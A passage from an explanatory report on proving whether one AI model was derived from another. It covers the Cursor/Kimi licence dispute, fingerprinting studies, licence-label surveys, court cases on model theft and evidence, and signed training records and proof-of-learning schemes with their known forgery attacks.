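More evidence came the same day from Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* (Heloir Yan, 2026) reports that Du found that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's and concluded that the model was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model". Du also asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell why the company wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees. Two other Moonshot employees confirmed the connection online, then deleted their posts.

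Cursor admitted within hours that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into that base, and that Cursor complied with the licence through its "inference partner terms". Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

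Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Derivation was settled within about a day, without anyone comparing weights. Most of the other elements of a breach also seem to be present. Kimi's display clause covers "any derivative works" and sets no minimum share of the original, so it doesn't matter that Cursor supplied three-quarters of the computing power. Heloir Yan puts Cursor's revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the threshold. The interface displayed the name "Composer 2" but not "Kimi".

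The case for a breach fails because Moonshot, which owns the model, says that it authorised the use. Neither company seems to have published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it waived the display clause or Moonshot chose not to complain. Heloir Yan considers the question open. VentureBeat calls the use commercially licensed but adds that Cursor may not originally have met the attribution requirement, which outsiders can't prove without the contract.

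Moonshot AI has since included such an exception in the public licence it released with Kimi K3 in July 2026. The licence keeps the display clause but exempts anyone who uses the model through the company's "certified inference partners". It also requires large businesses that sell direct access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first. Willison notes that the original Kimi K2 licence only added the display clause to the standard MIT text. K3's terms don't govern what Cursor did in March, but they make Cursor's explanation more plausible.

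Du was right about the model but apparently didn't know about the partnership. An owner who finds its model in somebody else's product should therefore ask its own sales department about it before accusing anyone publicly, bearing in mind that permission may have come through a hosting company.

Cursor has been more open since then. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's two phases of training, and Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base in the post announcing the report, *A technical report on Composer 2*. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company later built Composer 2.5 from the same base, which it would probably not have done if it were in dispute with Moonshot.

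### What does a matching tokenizer prove?

An outsider can often identify a tokenizer without seeing its file, because many services report how many tokens each request contained. Two tokenizers might cut the same line of code into 11 and 14 tokens. If the counts agree on hundreds of varied texts, the tokenizers are almost certainly the same. (Heloir Yan doesn't explain how Du made the comparison.)

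A match proves that the developer used the same tokenizer, which is easy to do without using the weights. Cisco gives the example of StableLM and Pythia, which both use the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-NeoX, though neither inherited weights from the other. Its Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for comparing models, reports tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the score for common origin because it would cause false positives.

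The strength of a match as evidence depends on how many unrelated developers use that tokenizer. Suppose an investigator thinks derivation is as likely as not, and one in 20 comparable but unrelated models uses Kimi's tokenizer. A derived model that keeps its parent's tokenizer will match, so the match raises the odds of derivation from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. If half of all unrelated models used the same tokenizer, the odds would rise only to 2:1. Tokens that a developer has recently invented, as in the Llama3-V case, are therefore better evidence than a popular vocabulary.

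Developers also tend to use the same tokenizer for several versions of a model, and those versions may have different licences. In Cursor's case, the tokenizer pointed to the Kimi family, but the specific version was given in the identifier.

A tokenizer mismatch is also inconclusive. It makes a simple fine-tune less likely, because new tokens need new rows in the embedding table, but a developer can replace the tokenizer and train the model further. For example, Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B have different tokenizers, yet their weights match closely.

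### Nvidia's Nemotron models and Qwen

Even when a company documents a model's parent, customers may not realise that another company's licence applies to the model. Nvidia, for example, sells its Nemotron models under one brand but made some from its own weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from Alibaba's Qwen. Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the start-up VAIL, tested whether they could still detect these origins after Nvidia's further training.

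They used two kinds of fingerprint. VAIL's comes from the logits a model produces for a fixed set of inputs, and Cisco's combines five measurements of the weights. For each Nemotron model, they counted the Qwen models among the 100 most similar models in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159 and among the 15 most similar in Cisco's catalogue of 184.

| Origin of the Nemotron models' weights | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Range for single models, VAIL | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco |
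|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 0–54% | 20.9% |
| Nvidia | 20.4% | 1–38% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0–18% | 0.0% |
| Share expected from the catalogue alone | 14.9% | – | 12.0% |

Both fingerprints put the three groups in the order that Nvidia's documentation predicts. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the models' shares among the groups 100,000 times. An ordering at least as clear occurred once with VAIL's fingerprints and never with Cisco's, which gives p-values of 0.00002 and 0.00001. These p-values are probably somewhat too low because some of the models are closely related. For example, seven of the 27 Qwen-based models in VAIL's catalogue belong to the OpenCodeReasoning series.

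Chang and colleagues call the result concordance with the documented lineage, not proof of it. They took each model's parentage from its documentation and checked whether the fingerprints agreed, so the study didn't identify any parent independently. The fingerprints may also respond to shared training data, architectures or teachers. For example, Nvidia's own models inherited no Qwen weights, yet VAIL's behavioural fingerprint places them closer to Qwen than the catalogue alone would predict, while Cisco's weight-based fingerprint does not. This difference could arise because Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, or because the two catalogues differ.

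These averages can't support a complaint about a single model because the results vary too much between models. At least one Nemotron model that descends from Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours, while Qwen models made up 38% of the neighbours of one of Nvidia's own models. An owner who suspects a particular model would do better to compare its weights directly with those of the alleged parent, for example with the permutation test.

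The models' names are another clue to their licences. All nine Llama-based models in VAIL's catalogue have names that begin with "Llama", as Meta requires. Only one of the 27 Qwen-based models has "Qwen" in its name, but the other 26 aren't necessarily in breach, because Apache 2.0, the usual licence for Qwen models, has no naming rule.

### How often do licence terms get lost?

Many publishers are less careful than Nvidia. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the licence labels of 908,449 models on Hugging Face that have a declared parent or descendant. Their software flagged 55.46% of the models for at least one problem, in most cases a missing, unknown or inconsistent label. The table shows what happens when a developer makes one model from another. An adapter is a small set of additional weights, such as those produced by LoRA.

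| Method | Parents without a licence label | Derived models without one | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Merging | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
| Quantisation | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |

A missing label isn't necessarily a breach, since the publisher may have included the licence in a file that the software didn't read. Replacing a restrictive licence is more serious, because the publisher is then telling users that they may do things the original owner forbids. Han and colleagues suspect that people who put a lot of money and private data into fine-tuning come to regard the result as entirely their own.

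Permissive licences have conditions too, and few publishers on Hugging Face make them easy to meet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models with MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD labels. Only 4.2% came with the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study. An owner who leaves out the text doesn't breach their own licence, but other people can't pass on a notice they never received.

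Applications seldom pass on the notice even when there is one. The researchers found 2,104 links between applications and models with complete paperwork, and the application preserved the model's copyright notice in only 121 of them (5.75%). Not all the others are breaches. The researchers found these links by searching for code that loads a model, and such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the user runs the program. A developer who publishes only that code hasn't redistributed the model.

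*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same research group, examined 362,424 links between models and applications and classed 35.5% as licence violations. In most of these, an application with a permissive licence used a model with a restrictive AI-specific licence, such as Llama's. Only 0.4% of applications that used such models kept a licence of the same type.

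The figure of 35.5% depends heavily on the rules used to identify violations. Under a set of European Commission rules that leaves out the special terms of AI licences, only 3.2% of the same links counted as violations. Those terms matter, but the higher figure probably overstates the number of breaches. Many AI licences let developers choose any licence for their application's own code, provided that they include the model's terms, and an MIT label on the application doesn't show whether they did.

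Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found licence conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains of applications, models and datasets. They counted as conflicts both missing licences and small differences between MIT and Apache 2.0, which developers routinely combine. They reported 60 conflicts to the projects' developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight of those by the time of writing. Eleven confirmations are little support for the 52% rate, though the other 49 reports may still be right, since half of the licence discussions about language models on Hugging Face were still open.

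### What automated checks can catch

Software is good at checking what publishers have written down. It can find a missing licence file, or a Llama derivative that has an Apache label or a name that doesn't begin with "Llama". It can also trace long model ancestries that would take a person hours to follow. One merged model in Han and colleagues' data lists three parents but has 19 ancestors, one of which has a licence that forbids commercial use.

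LicenseRec, the checker that Jewitt, Li and colleagues built, also found a suitable alternative licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Relicensing a commercial product does not resolve the conflict if its model carries a non-commercial licence, so the developer has to choose another model.

Unusual clauses are harder to check. ScanCode LicenseDB, the licence database of a widely used scanner, lists Moonshot's modified MIT licence as "Permissive" despite the display clause. A company that checked only the category would not learn that it might have to display Kimi's name in its product. Wang and colleagues used language models to extract what each licence allows, forbids and requires. Their best version scored 89% on AI licences, compared with 81% for an older tool, on a measure that accounts for both missed and false terms. The method can help find clauses for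 a lawyer to read, but it makes too many errors to replace the lawyer.

These checks also depend on publishers naming the parent model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues started from 1.9 million Hugging Face models, of which only 29.6% named one. Forensic tests could fill some of the gaps. Cisco's kit, for example, can compare a model's weights with a database of about 150 base models and suggest likely parents. A checker could then apply those parents' licences. On Cisco's own benchmark of 111 pairs, the kit made four mistakes, all on models that had been drastically changed, for example by cutting 12 layers to four. However, the kit needs the model's weights, and Cursor had not published the weights of Composer 2.

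A checker could not have determined whether there was a breach, even given the identity of Composer 2's parent model. It could have found the display clause and detected that Cursor's interface didn't mention Kimi, but somebody would still have had to look up Cursor's revenue and ask Moonshot or Fireworks for the contract.

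## Would this evidence stand up in court?

Deriving one model from another isn't unlawful in itself. Moonshot had authorised Cursor's use, so it had no complaint. An owner who gave no permission still needs a recognised legal claim, usually under trade-secret law, contract or copyright.

### Which legal claims can derivation support?

| Claim | What the owner must prove besides derivation | Main weakness |
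|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | the weights were secret, the owner took reasonable steps to protect them, and the other side obtained or used them improperly | useless for published weights |
| Contract | the other side accepted the terms and broke one of them | doesn't bind anyone who never agreed |
| Copyright | the law protects weights, the owner holds the right, and the copying was unauthorised | the first point is unsettled |

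In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights stored on a developer's own servers and protected by passwords and confidentiality agreements should qualify. The owner must also show improper means, such as theft, bribery or an employee's breach of confidence. A test on the weights can show that the other side used them, but the owner needs other evidence, such as download logs, to show how the other side obtained them.

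Under the Act, reverse engineering and independent development are not improper. A distiller could therefore argue that it only studied answers that any customer may buy. The argument is weaker if the distiller used false accounts or took answers on a huge scale. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court accepted that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone may look up a single quote.

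China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* includes two decisions that suggest how courts might treat secrets in AI. In the first, the court protected a method for purifying a protein because the full sequence of steps, with its quantities and settings, was not public, although specialists already knew some of the steps. By the same reasoning, a training recipe could be secret even if every technique in it comes from a published paper. In the second, a compressor maker won 166 million yuan from a rival group that two of its own employees had helped to found. Part of the evidence was that the rival's product codes corresponded to the secret design data, and the rival had no reasonable explanation. A leftover model identifier, like the one in Cursor's traffic, could be used as similar evidence.

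An owner who sues for breach of contract doesn't have to prove that the weights were secret or that copyright covers them. But if a distiller got its accounts from a reseller, the provider may have a contract only with the reseller. Similarly, someone who got open weights from a third party may say that they never accepted the licence.

Copyright would bind these people too, but US law protects only works with a human author, and an optimisation procedure sets a model's weights. An owner could argue that people chose the data, the architecture and the training settings, but it isn't clear that a court would agree. The program code around a model is easier to protect, though a copier can rewrite it.

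### How far does the Suno ruling reach?

On 31 July 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled that a model's weights can contain copies of songs. GEMA, which manages music rights for German composers, had sued Suno, an American company whose model generates music, over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's lyrics, its title and a general style, such as "Disco, late 70s". They gave no instructions about melody or harmony, but Suno's model returned recognisable versions of the songs.

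Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on the songs. The court inferred from the outputs that the songs were also in the finished model. It reasoned that lyrics don't determine a tune, and that the matches were too long and complex to be chance. The court considered it irrelevant that the information was spread over many weights, much as information can be spread through a JPEG file, because a user could make the songs audible again. It held that Germany's copyright exception for text and data mining covers copies that prepare material for analysis but not copies that remain in the model.

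The ruling helps songwriters, but the court did not decide whether a developer holds copyright in its model's weights, because neither side had asked it to. If a thief put stolen weights on a German server, the owners of any songs in them might be able to sue over those songs, but the ruling would not help the model's developer.

The judgment also concerns only six songs, two versions of Suno's model and, where it deals with the weights, copies stored in Germany. It is not yet final, according to the law firm CMS. An appeal is also pending against the Munich court's similar decision in GEMA's favour against OpenAI in November 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

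The court drew a conclusion about the weights from outputs alone, which is the most interesting part of the case for forensics. GEMA had sent 338 prompts about the six songs, 176 of them about one song, but submitted only one output per song. The court found this immaterial. That is reasonable for a whole melody, which an unrelated model would almost never reproduce by chance, but it would be a serious mistake with a weak fingerprint. If an unrelated model gave the expected answer 1% of the time, 176 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one match.

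### The Beijing court that compared two models

No court seems to have ruled on a statistical model fingerprint. The closest case is a dispute over a filter that turns users' faces into manga characters. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, introduced the filter on 15 June 2020. Seven weeks later Yiruike launched a similar one in its app B612, and Douyin sued the company for copying the structure and parameters of the model behind its filter.

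*科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of exemplary legal cases from a Beijing Communist Party office for legal affairs (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), describes the evidence. Technical experts compared the pictures and the models. The pictures shared a style, small details and even flaws. The models were very similar in their structure, resolution and activation functions, and in the data of their convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Yiruike said an outside developer had made its model independently, but couldn't produce adequate records of the development, training or tuning.

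Douyin won 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the award on 31 March 2025. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains that the court protected the model under unfair-competition law, not copyright. According to the Supreme People's Court's summary, translated by China IP Law Update, the judges found it "highly probable" that Yiruike had used Douyin's model. They considered whether Yiruike could have accessed the model, how similar the two models were, and whether there was evidence of independent development.

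Some of the technical similarities are better evidence than others. Many unrelated models share a resolution or an activation function, but matching numbers in the convolutional layers would be hard to explain innocently. Neither official summary gives a similarity score, an error rate or a comparison with unrelated models, so outsiders can't judge how strong the match was. The Beijing collection warns that some similarity is lawful, for example when two developers build on the same public research.

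### What convicted Linwei Ding?

The best-known American prosecution over AI secrets involved no comparison of models. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the documents concerned AI chip technology, and Ding wanted to build a start-up in China.

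Ding's lawyers concentrated on the law, arguing that the copied documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). After an 11-day trial in January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

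In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that he had intended or known that the Chinese government would benefit, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the convictions for it. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Ding was sentenced to one year minus one day and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

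If Ding had taken weights instead of documents, a test on a later model might have shown that somebody used them, but it could not have shown who took them or what that person knew and intended.

### Would a US judge admit the tests?

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert applied a reliable method reliably. *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze) lists the Supreme Court's factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993): whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The Court also mentioned standards that control how the method is used. Judges have discretion in weighing these factors,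 and a method need not satisfy all of them.

| Factor | Exact p-value | Accuracy on a benchmark | Similarity score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | good: others can try it on models with known histories | good, for the kinds of model in the benchmark | poor until someone sets a threshold |
| Known error rate | false positives: yes, if the assumptions hold; missed copies: no | an estimate, often from few unrelated models | none |
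| Standards | clear assumptions, but no agreed protocol | no agreed benchmark | no agreed threshold |
| Peer review | varies by method | varies by method | varies by method |
| General acceptance | the statistics are standard, but their use on models is new | unsettled | weak |

Exact p-values are strongest as evidence of a test's error rate. The other side's best response is to attack the test's assumptions. To defend the permutation test on weights, the owner would then need its own training code to show that the assumptions hold. To defend the training-order test, it would have to prove that the recorded order is genuine.

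Benchmark accuracy is easier to challenge. As Afroze points out about AI tools in general, success on a test set doesn't establish that a tool works in real conditions. Judges don't always insist on proof that it does. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), an appeals court admitted results from STRmix, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, without requiring separate error rates for more complex mixtures. A judge might therefore accept a single average false-positive rate for a provenance test. That would be unfair to a developer who trained on nearly the same data as the owner, so the developer's lawyers should ask for the rate on models like their client's.

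A bare similarity score, such as the 0.927 in the Pangu dispute, should fail in court because it has no error rate. Even a well-tested method is no use if it tests for something other than what is in dispute. A test on weights, for example, can't show whether the defendant trained on the outputs of the owner's model.

Owners who rely on secret software also risk a dispute over whether its source code must be disclosed. Afroze describes two cases, from 2012 and 2015, in which courts refused to make developers of DNA software reveal their source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), however, a New Jersey court ordered disclosure to the defence under a protective order, which limits who may see the material. Using published code avoids this dispute. The expert should also use the version of the code that researchers evaluated, because the published error rates may not apply to another version.

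An owner might use a black-box test only to pick out a suspect model, and rely on the weights at trial. In *United States v. Miller* (2021), a court treated a facial-recognition match similarly, as a lead that a detective then confirmed. Afroze objects that the match had already influenced the detective. A calculation on weights is less vulnerable to this, since its result doesn't depend on what the expert expects to find. But the owner should still reveal how many models it screened, and correct the p-value if it tested the weights of several.

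### How would a German court treat them?

In German civil courts, section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets judges decide freely whether the evidence has convinced them of a fact. The judges normally appoint any expert themselves, and there is no counterpart to a Daubert hearing.

In the Suno case, Munich Regional Court I refused Suno's request for an expert opinion on whether the model stored the six songs. It refused partly because it saw some of the question as a legal one, and partly because Suno had described no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. It also found that the report from Suno's own expert lacked supporting facts.

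An owner in Germany could therefore put a similarity score before the court without first proving an error rate, although the judges might give the score little weight. The accused developer should offer a specific explanation for the similarity, such as a shared dataset or a common ancestor, with evidence that the court can check. A general claim that models often resemble each other is not enough.

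Afroze proposes that courts draw on the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, including many that the police use. Missing documentation would then count against admitting a system's results. The proposal is not current law, and a company's private test of a rival's model may not be a high-risk system.

### What does disclosure change?

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant files from the other, though much of the research on black-box tests assumes that the investigator will never have such access. Both companies will want to keep their weights secret, but a judge can let a neutral expert examine both sets and report only the results.

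The expert must first check that the company has handed over the model it uses in its live service, since a dishonest company could supply a harmless one. The expert can send prompts to the service and use an identity test, such as model equality testing, to check whether the disclosed weights produce the same answers. Server records should also show which file the service loads.

An expert who has the right weights can run an exact test instead of guessing from a model's answers. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, could settle a case like the Pangu dispute, and a training log may record which file the run started from.

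Disclosure changes distillation cases most, because the provider's logs of prompts and answers can be compared with the files the accused company trained on. If a million of the same exchanges are in both, nobody needs a statistical test to show that the provider's answers were in the training data. The expert would still have to find out how the exchanges got there, for example from invoices and account records.

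A US judge will dismiss a complaint that doesn't allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, so a model's owner needs some evidence from the start. A black-box match that is too weak to win the case may be enough to avoid dismissal, especially with an insider's account or suspicious logs.

German courts order less disclosure. When Suno asked for all of GEMA's licensing contracts for the songs, Munich Regional Court I refused to order their disclosure because the documents already submitted were enough to show that GEMA could sue. German copyright law lets a copyright owner demand an inspection if infringement is sufficiently likely, but this helps a model's owner only if copyright covers something the other side copied.

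Developers often delete old checkpoints to save space, so the owner should ask the other side, in writing and as early as possible, to keep its checkpoints, logs and training data. US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep. In the Beijing case, Yiruike's lack of development records counted against it even though nobody had shown that it destroyed any.

### How should an investigator handle the evidence?

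Police record everyone who handles a piece of physical evidence. Afroze notes that evidence from AI systems usually lacks such a record, even though the model version, data cleaning or threshold setting can determine the result.

The usual safeguard for files is a cryptographic hash. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing any part of the file gives a completely different result. The investigator calculates the hash on receiving the weights, works only on copies, and checks the hash again before each test. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the investigator received it, but not where it came from. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, so different hashes don't prove that the models are different.

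Evidence from an API is harder to preserve because the company can replace the model behind it at any time. For each request, the investigator should save the full text sent and received, the time, the account, the model name and the sampling settings. It also helps to send the same prompts to control models on the same day, and to have a notary or the other side's expert watch. In one software dispute in the Beijing collection, notaries helped a company gather evidence it had struggled to get.

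Investigators should also keep records of failed attempts, since the other side probably has its own. Suno gave the court an analysis of GEMA's 3,779 prompts and argued that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of complex requests. The court answered that only 338 of the prompts concerned the six songs. An expert who had hidden failed tests would do much worse under cross-examination.

Before the first test, the investigator should write down:

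1. the question, for example whether the two sets of weights are independent;
2. the statistic and the exact version of the code;
3. the control models and the reason for choosing each;
4. the threshold and the number of tests;
5. what will happen if a test crashes or the API changes.

The investigator should then deposit a hash of this plan with a trusted timestamp. A colleague can also replace the models' names with codes, so that the expert doesn't know which one is the suspect. If the suspect were interchangeable with the other 19 models in a set of 20, it would rank first 5% of the time by chance. A first-place ranking is therefore too weak to settle a case, but hiding the names guards against an expert who unconsciously favours the client.

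An expert's report should describe the strength of the evidence and leave the verdict to the court. Courts are used to this from DNA software, which reports likelihood ratios. For a test on weights, the expert might write that thousands of hidden units occupy the same positions in both models, that this is expected if one model derives from the other, and that independent models would match this closely less than once in a million comparisons. The expert should add that the test can't rule out a common ancestor or show which model came first. The report shouldn't say that the defendant stole the model, because that depends on permission, access and intent, which the expert hasn't tested.

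## Can records kept from the start replace forensic tests?

Yiruike lost the face-filter case in Beijing partly because it couldn't document how its model was made. A developer can prepare for such a dispute by recording each stage of training in a form that is hard to alter. Outsiders can then check the developer's account instead of reconstructing the history from the finished model.

Suppose a firm, Birch, releases a model, and its rival Alder accuses it of fine-tuning Alder's secret model. Birch replies that it started from random weights, and offers its signed logs and the checkpoints it saved during training. How much this proves depends on what Birch recorded and when it committed to the record.

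### Signed weight files

Birch can start by signing the files it releases. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Birch's software hashes every file in the release, including the weights and the tokenizer, lists the hashes, and signs the list with Birch's private key. A customer recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, someone with Birch's key signed exactly these files.

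Birch can also sign through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an identity such as an email address. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the service records these signatures in a public log. The log entry helps Birch show that the files existed by a certain date.

A signature doesn't show how the weights were made. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to check Llama 3.1 70B with Nvidia's certificate. The check confirms that Nvidia published the files, although Meta trained the model. If Birch had stolen Alder's weights, it could sign them just as easily.

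CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing. If Alder signs everything it releases, nobody else can pass off a file as Alder's. But signing doesn't stop a thief from passing off Alder's model as their own. The thief can leave out Alder's signature and change one of the seven billion weights, which gives the file a new hash. Tests on the weights would still identify the model after far larger changes.

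### Bills of materials

Birch could also sign a statement of what went into the model. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes an AI bill of materials as a standard, auditable record of the datasets, weights and methods behind a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists claims about training that such a record could include: the data and code versions, software environment, settings, random seed, chip type, and the run's times and log. The signature ties these claims to the hash of the finished weights, so nobody can attach them to another model.

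The most important entry for Alder is the model that training started from. A fine-tuned model's record should give the hash of its parent, and the parent's record should give the hash of the model before it. A licence checker could then follow the chain without guessing from names. The record also needs a separate entry for models that generated training data, because otherwise a model distilled from Alder's answers would appear unconnected to Alder.

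All of this is still Birch's own account. CoSAI's standard wording for a provenance claim ends "as attested by identity A", which leaves customers to decide whether they trust A. The signature makes it hard for Birch to deny or change its statement later, but Birch could still have signed a false statement.

### Repeating parts of the training

A verifier can test Birch's account by redoing some of the work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a procedure for this:

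1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and notes the settings and which examples each step used.
2. The developer hashes the training examples, encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, and publishes a signed, timestamped copy.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the developer named.
4. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and measures the distance between the result and the weights the developer saved.
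5. The verifier accepts the interval if the distance is below a set tolerance.

The third step deals with a thief who fine-tunes Alder's model, keeps genuine records of the fine-tuning, and claims the starting weights came from a lucky random initialisation. If Birch started from an existing model, it must also supply a proof of learning for that model.

The record takes up a lot of space. If Birch trained for 100,000 steps and saved its weights every 1,000 steps, at two bytes per weight, it would have 100 files of 14 gigabytes each, or 1.4 terabytes. An exact repeat also needs the optimiser's running averages, which take up still more space. Checking one interval would take 1% of the computation used in the original training.

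The verifier can therefore repeat only a few intervals, and has to choose them well. A thief needs to fake only one step, the jump from random weights to Alder's finished ones. Jia and colleagues have the verifier check the largest changes in each pass through the data, because that jump should be among them.

### How to forge the checkpoints

The weak point is the tolerance, since a forged record can pass if its errors are small enough. The verifier needs a tolerance because two runs of the same training step rarely give identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, and different chips add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

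*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented the first attack within months. In one version, the forger places false checkpoints along a line from a chosen starting point to the stolen weights, with each gap smaller than the tolerance. The forger then alters the training data so that repeating a step hardly moves the weights.

A year later, a team that included all seven inventors of proof of learning examined this attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that it worked only if the verifier allowed a generous tolerance, in one case a 10% difference after 100 steps, and that checking shorter intervals could stop it. But they also found attacks that needed less computation and worked whatever settings the verifier used. One weakness was the rule of checking the largest changes, because a forger who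 knows the rule can control which intervals the verifier repeats. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training behaves.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggested repeating a few intervals of training and checking all of them with tests that need less computation, such as looking for sudden changes in the weights or in the model's error. This makes forgery harder but does not rule it out.

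### Training that anyone can repeat exactly

If repeating the training gives exactly the same weights, the verifier doesn't have to allow for small differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) achieved this for a model with 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order of every addition, the order of the data and the way random numbers are drawn. Gensyn, the company behind the model, published the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 of the 80,957 training steps, and a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer and check whether the hashes match. No single auditor could afford to repeat the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps.

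The published seed also allows a stronger check on the starting point, because a forger could not expect to find a seed that produces Alder's trained weights.

Making the training exactly repeatable slowed it about fivefold on the same 48 processors. For a model that costs $10 million to train, a similar slowdown might add tens of millions of dollars in computing costs to prepare for a dispute that may never happen.

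Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, offer a compromise that needs much less computation. Their software adds a compact fingerprint of the weights to a signed log after every update, and repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, while training continues. Training a model with two billion weights this way took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training.

A random check works well against cheating spread over many updates. If *k* updates are false, the chance of repeating at least one of them is

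1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is 63% for 100 false updates and more than 99% for 500. For a single false update it is only 1%, so on its own the random check would almost certainly miss a thief's one jump to stolen weights. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer can't tamper with the program that signs the log. That program runs on the trainer's own computers and relies on disguised code for protection, which may not be enough against a company determined to hide a theft.

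### Hardware attestation

Some processors with a protected area and a secret key from the manufacturer can do the signing instead. The processor hashes the software it loads and signs a report that outsiders can check with the manufacturer's certificate. If the software also hashes its inputs and outputs, the report could show which program, starting weights and data produced Birch's model, without anyone having to repeat the training. The same method can show which weight file a server is using to answer customers.

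The verifier then has to trust the manufacturer's keys and built-in software and the chip's resistance to leaks, and the method works only on certain processors (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Birch may also own the machine, which would give it plenty of time to attack the chip physically. Hardware can't attest to a finished run, so Birch must have switched the feature on before training.

### Proofs that hide the weights

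A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. Birch first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its weights without revealing them. With each answer, Birch can then supply a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. To do this, it turns the model's calculations into equations, which a verifier checks with random challenges. One common technique checks a sum of a billion terms in about 30 rounds, and a false total has almost no chance of passing.

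Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. The table shows some of the performance figures that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collect in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. They warn that the figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they aren't directly comparable.

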